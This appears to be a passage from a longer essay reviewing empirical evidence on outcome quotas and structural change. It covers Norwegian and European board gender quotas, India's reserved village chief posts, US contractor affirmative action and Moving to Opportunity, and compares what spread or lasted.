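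### Norway's boardrooms

In late 2003, Norway passed a law requiring that women and men each hold at least 40% of the board seats at public limited companies, which can raise capital from the public. Its supporters hoped it would bring more women into top corporate jobs and narrow the gender pay gap in those jobs. In *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?*, Bertrand, Black and colleagues (2019) studied both outcomes. Companies with few women on their boards had to change the most, so the economists could compare them with companies already closer to the quota.

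The women who joined boards after the reform were better qualified on many measures than those who served before it, and the gender gap in earnings within boards fell substantially. This counts against the fear that companies would have to appoint weak candidates. But Bertrand and colleagues found no robust evidence that other women in the same companies benefited. Seven years after the quota took full effect, they concluded that it had done very little for women in business beyond those who got the seats.

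Figures from Statistics Norway's *Board and management in limited companies* (2025) show the same contrast two decades after the law.

| Type of company | Women among board members | Women among general managers |
|---|---|---|
| Public limited | 44.1% of 1,377 | 10.6% of 226 |
| Private limited | 21.1% of 740,313 | 17.7% of 278,711 |

Men run about nine in ten of the companies whose boards have parity, so an auditor who checked only the boards would learn nothing about who manages the companies. Women run a larger share of private companies, but many of those are tiny, so the table does not show that the quota held women back.

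The quota covered little of Norwegian business. Public limited companies have fewer than two in every thousand of the board posts counted in the table, so the law could raise women's share of board posts nationally only if other companies followed, and they mostly did not. Capital Business' *Norway to extend quotas for women on company boards* (2023) reports that this share rose from about 15% to 20% in about twenty years. The government announced that it would extend the quota in stages, to about 20,000 companies by 2028.

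A longer follow-up, *Direct and spillover effects of board gender quotas* (Garcia-Blandon, 2023), found no effect on women's representation at other levels of management. The number of female executive directors (board members who also help run the company) even fell, though this effect weakened over time. A company can meet a board quota by appointing outsiders, without changing its management.

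### Did board quotas spread elsewhere?

Other European countries had results similar to Norway's. In *Did Board Gender Quotas Break the Glass Ceiling in Europe?*, Matsa and Miller (2025) used 25 years of data on large public companies in nine European countries with quotas. Women's share of non-executive directors rose by 20 percentage points within six years of a quota, while their share of chief executives and other senior executives hardly changed.

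Germany went further in 2021 and required large public companies to have at least one woman on the top executive team itself. *A Gender Quota for Top Executives* (Matsa and Miller, 2026) found that women's representation on these teams rose by about two thirds. Most of the new executives worked in human resources or niche roles. The number of female chief executives did not rise, and neither the share of women among lower managers nor company policies on gender equality changed significantly. This fits Fredman's distinction between composition and structure.

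The link between appointing female directors and appointing female executives disappears under board quotas. It does appear among American companies, which were more likely to add a woman to the executive team when their boards became more diverse, according to Matsa in an article by Kellogg Insight (2026). But most of those companies chose their directors freely. A company that wants more women in senior posts may appoint female directors and female executives for that same reason, in which case neither appointment caused the other. A quota removes that explanation because it brings in women whether or not the company wanted them.

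Two recent studies dispute the conclusion that quotas have no wider effect. In *Changing the Board Game*, Guiso, Schivardi and Zaccaria (2026) examined a 2011 Italian law that required listed and state-controlled companies to give women at least a fifth of board seats, and later more. They studied the boards of companies the law did not cover, rather than lower ranks, and compared those that had shared a director with a covered company before the reform with similar companies that had not.

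By 2022, women's share of seats had risen 2.6 percentage points more on the connected boards than on the others, from a starting level of about 10%. That amounts to roughly 1,800 additional women, compared with an estimated 1,500 to 2,600 on the boards the law covered. Companies one step further away, which shared a director with a connected company, added over 700 more women.

About a fifth of the increase came from connected companies recruiting from regulated boards, which now had more women. Guiso and colleagues attribute much of the rest to better searching. Regulated companies had to look beyond their directors' acquaintances and found more good candidates than they had seats for, so they could pass names on. The men connected companies appointed after the reform were also more experienced and had fewer ties to the existing directors, which suggests that the companies had changed how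 they recruited rather than what they thought of women.

Falconieri, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Board Gender Quotas and Female CEOs in Private Firms*, studied chief executive appointments in eleven European countries from 2000 to 2020. Most board gender quotas did not apply to private firms, but some of these firms were in industries with listed companies that had to comply. In those industries, the number of women appointed rose by 8% to 13% relative to other industries in the same country. Women received 18.5% of all appointments in the data, so if the number of men stayed the same, an increase of that size would raise women's share by one to two percentage points. The effect appeared only where quotas had firm deadlines and credible penalties.

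That estimate concerns the number of women appointed, so it could partly reflect a general rise in turnover at the top of those industries, although the researchers allow for the number of firms. Norway is not in their data. Neither study contradicts what Bertrand and colleagues found about women lower down in regulated companies, and Guiso and colleagues note that earlier research found no benefit for such women in Italy either. But both studies challenge the assumption that companies outside a quota are unaffected by it. If those companies also change, comparing regulated companies with them will make the quota look less effective than it was.

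### Women as village chiefs in India

India reserves some village council leadership posts for women. West Bengal chose at random which councils had to have a woman as chief, so villages with and without a reserved post should have been alike on average beforehand. The policy's effects are therefore much easier to isolate than those of the European reforms.

In *Powerful Women*, Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2009) tested whether living under a female chief changed how people judged female leaders. The survey covered 6,642 men and 6,568 women, according to the Gender Action Portal's summary. Villagers rated hypothetical leaders who performed identically but differed in sex. In villages where a quota had never required the council to have a female chief, they rated the women as less effective. In villages that had experienced the quota, that bias was gone. J-PAL, a research centre that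 runs randomised trials, reports that men there rated the hypothetical woman higher, if anything.

Experience changed men's beliefs about women's competence but not their stated preference for male leaders. Women's attitudes changed little, partly because they were less biased to begin with and partly because they knew less about local politics.

Coate and Loury showed that a quota could either end a stereotype or confirm it. Beaman and colleagues found that villagers rated their female chiefs as less effective the first time they had one, but not the second time. Anyone who evaluated the quota early might have wrongly concluded that it confirmed the stereotype.

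Some councils reserved the post of chief for a woman in both 1998 and 2003. J-PAL reports that after the May 2008 election, women made up 10.7% of elected members in those councils, compared with 4.9% in others, and almost 18% of chiefs, compared with less than 10%. The quota therefore had a lasting effect on seats that men could also contest, but parity did not last. In councils where every chief had been a woman for ten years, men won more than four fifths of the posts once they could stand again.

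In a second study, *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, Beaman, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used 8,453 surveys of parents and of adolescents aged 11 to 15 in 495 villages. Parents had higher ambitions for sons than for daughters, and adolescent boys had higher ambitions than girls. After two terms under a female chief, these gaps were 25% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents.

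Girls' schooling and housework changed too. In villages that had never had a reserved post, boys were 6% more likely than girls to attend school, and girls did 79 minutes more housework a day. J-PAL reports that after two reserved terms, the schooling gap disappeared and the housework gap fell by 18 minutes. Beaman and colleagues found no change in young women's job opportunities, so they attribute the results mainly to the example the chiefs set. In Young's terms, the quota changed norms, which are part of the structure, but not the labour market in which the girls would later look for work.

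### American contractors after the duty ended

From 1965 until January 2025, companies with sizeable federal contracts had to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities at least in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Companies set numerical goals but did not have to reach them. Enforcement was light. The responsible agency reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004 and had barred only 43 companies from federal business by 2001.

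In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, the economist Conrad Miller (2017) studied what happened when a company lost its government contracts and its affirmative action duty lapsed. Companies gain and lose contracts mainly because of what the government is buying, so the timing should have little to do with whom they employ. His main sample covered 36,030 workplaces that became contractors between 1978 and 2004, which he compared with workplaces that never did.

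Relative to the comparison group, the Black share of employees was flat before the first contract and had risen about 0.8 percentage points five years later. It rose another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract. In a workplace with 1,000 employees, 135 of them Black, that would mean eight more Black employees while the duty applied and another eight afterwards. In the main estimate, growth slowed from 0.32 points a year to 0.17 when the duty ended, close to its initial rate.

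Miller thinks it unlikely that former contractors kept up their hiring of Black workers in the hope of winning new contracts. They had about the same chance of a future contract as companies that had never held one, and the gains lasted equally well whether or not a new contract came. He thinks better screening is part of the explanation. An employer who has to find more Black workers may train recruiters, develop job tests or build links with schools, and these investments remain useful afterwards. His evidence for this is only suggestive, and he cannot rule out that employers changed their beliefs or that Black workers preferred workplaces with more Black colleagues.

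The result is weak evidence for or against Coate and Loury's prediction. Workers can apply elsewhere, so their incentives to acquire a skill barely change when a single employer gains or loses a federal contract.

An earlier study by Fidan Kurtulus, using some of the same data, found an initial effect of less than 0.1 points that vanished within four years. Miller attributes the difference to the comparison group. Suppose a contract permanently raises the Black share by 0.8 points, and half of the companies without a contract today used to have one. The average Black share at companies without a contract would then be 0.4 points higher than if none of them had ever had one, so comparing them with current contractors would show only half of the effect.

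*Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) poses the more serious challenge. It applies a design based on Miller's to later census records of employers and employees, from 2000 to 2014, and finds no effect on hiring or employment for any minority group. Even audits of randomly chosen companies made no difference. A 2025 version, which looks at companies that came under the duty from 2001, reports that audited workplaces could comply with the law as written without making changes that affected their workforce. Companies may have come to meet the duty through paperwork alone, or they may already have made the easier improvements.

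President Trump revoked the order behind the duty on 21 January 2025, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the remaining rules, effective 26 October 2026. Miller's findings are a poor guide to what will follow, because the companies he studied lost the duty one at a time while other employers kept it, but this time every contractor lost it at once. There may also be few recent gains to lose if the duty achieved nothing after 2000.

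### Why did some gains spread or last?

In the cases with lasting effects, the requirement seems to have changed how people chose. Indian voters saw women govern and revised their opinion of them. Contractors may have improved their recruiting, and Italian companies found candidates their directors did not know. Norway's board seats gave women little direct control over ordinary hiring and promotion, and most employees rarely see a non-executive director at work.

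This explanation does not fit Germany, where companies also recruited women from outside their usual networks but no effects had spread to lower ranks by the time Matsa and Miller looked. Time may be part of the reason, since the German law is only five years old and Indian villagers did not rate a female chief as highly as a man until they had their second. Enforcement also matters, judging by the American audits and the private firms that Falconieri and colleagues studied. But enforcement can't explain Norway, where companies complied and the benefits still did not extend beyond the board.

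### Moving families to better-off neighbourhoods

Moving to Opportunity changed where families lived without setting a target for their outcomes. Between 1994 and 1998, the American government held a lottery among 4,604 families in public housing in very poor districts of five cities. Some won a housing voucher usable only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%, some won an ordinary voucher, and the rest got no voucher. Early evaluations found that adults who moved were healthier but did not earn more.

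Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz returned to the experiment in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (2016), by which time many of the children were adults with tax records. Among those under 13 at the time of the lottery, the offer of a restricted voucher raised yearly income in their mid-twenties by $1,624 on average. Only about 47% of their families had used it. If the offer did nothing for families who stayed put, the effect of moving was

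1,624 / 0.47 ≈ $3,500 a year,

about 31% more than the $11,270 that similar children in the control group earned. Children who had moved young were also more likely to go to college.

Teenagers who were 13 to 18 at the time of the lottery did not benefit. They later earned somewhat less than the control group, though the difference could be due to chance. Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving disrupts a child's life, and that only younger children spent long enough in the new neighbourhood to make up for it. The work on credit by Bakker and colleagues is consistent with this.

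The families had all volunteered for the lottery and came from some of the poorest housing in the country, so the effect on a typical family could be smaller. Even with the gain, the children's incomes were less than $15,000. The experiment also moved some families out of bad neighbourhoods without changing conditions for those who stayed, so it shows that surroundings affect earnings but not how to improve those surroundings.

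In a later experiment in the Seattle area, *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, Peter Bergman, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2024) studied why families with housing vouchers so often stay in poor districts. They offered some families help with finding a flat, dealing with landlords and paying deposits. The share who moved to areas where poor children tend to do well rose from 15% to 53%. Many families seem to have been living where they could find a home rather than where they wanted to live, which supports Young's suspicion of apparent preferences. The effect on the children's earnings won't be known for years.

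### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools can also try to help individuals without changing the school. Wisconsin predicts each middle-grade pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and gives its public schools the scores, so staff can concentrate on the pupils at greatest risk. Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe evaluated nearly a decade of this system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023).

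The scores ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of the cutoff for receiving one, who should have been nearly alike otherwise. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data were also consistent with no effect. This comparison covers only pupils near a cutoff. If the warnings had no effect, it also can't show whether they were useless or the schools had no counsellors to act on them.

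Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently using only information about pupils' surroundings, such as their school and district. Suppose, for example, that every pupil in one school has a 70% chance of graduating, and every pupil in nine other schools has a 95% chance. A score that gave each pupil the correct figure would be accurate, but anyone who knew which school a pupil attended could predict equally well. The state could send the money to the first school and help everyone in it.

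They take this as support for the view, common among education researchers, that dropping out depends heavily on structural factors. There is good evidence that these factors predict dropping out. But a school with many dropouts may have poor teaching, or it may enrol children whose families have just lost their homes, and those problems need different remedies. Nobody in this study changed a school to see whether more pupils graduated.

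### Comparing parity with changed conditions

Rules about outcomes can alter part of a structure, and outcomes can improve without structural change. Requiring female chiefs changed norms in Indian villages, and outcome rules may have changed recruiting in American workplaces. In Norway and Germany, such rules changed little beyond the posts they covered. Moving to Opportunity raised young children's later incomes by changing their position within a structure that stayed the same. The Wisconsin scores did not change the schools or, as far as anyone can tell, the results.

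The sizes of these effects cannot be compared because shares of board seats, girls' ambitions and yearly incomes have no common scale, and because the studies followed people for different lengths of time, from a few years to two decades.

Results for one kind of group may not hold for another, even under the same law. Miller found that the contractors' duty raised employment of Black and Hispanic workers but had minimal impact on women's. Results for women may not hold for racial groups either, and one likely reason is that girls and boys grow up in the same homes. Indian parents who came to think better of their daughters' prospects could send them to the same school as their sons. But Black parents in a segregated American city may have only the local school to send their children to, however ambitious they are for them.

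The institutions also differ, since a village chief governs in public and faces voters, while a director is one member of a board that meets in private. Even in elected politics, quotas do not always have the same effect. Geys and Sørensen (2020) report in *Meagre policy effects of gender quotas* that getting more women onto the executive boards of Norwegian local governments may not have changed their policies much. Norway was already far more equal than India when its quotas began, so voters and politicians may have had less to learn.

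Researchers also can't predict the effect of a national policy simply by adding up local gains. If a contractor hires eight more Black workers, some may have left jobs at another company in the city. Those moves would raise the contractor's share of Black workers without raising Black employment in the city. Families who move to better districts may also push up rents there or take school places that other poor children would have had. Moving to Opportunity was too small for this to matter much, but a programme for every family in public housing would be large enough for these effects to matter.
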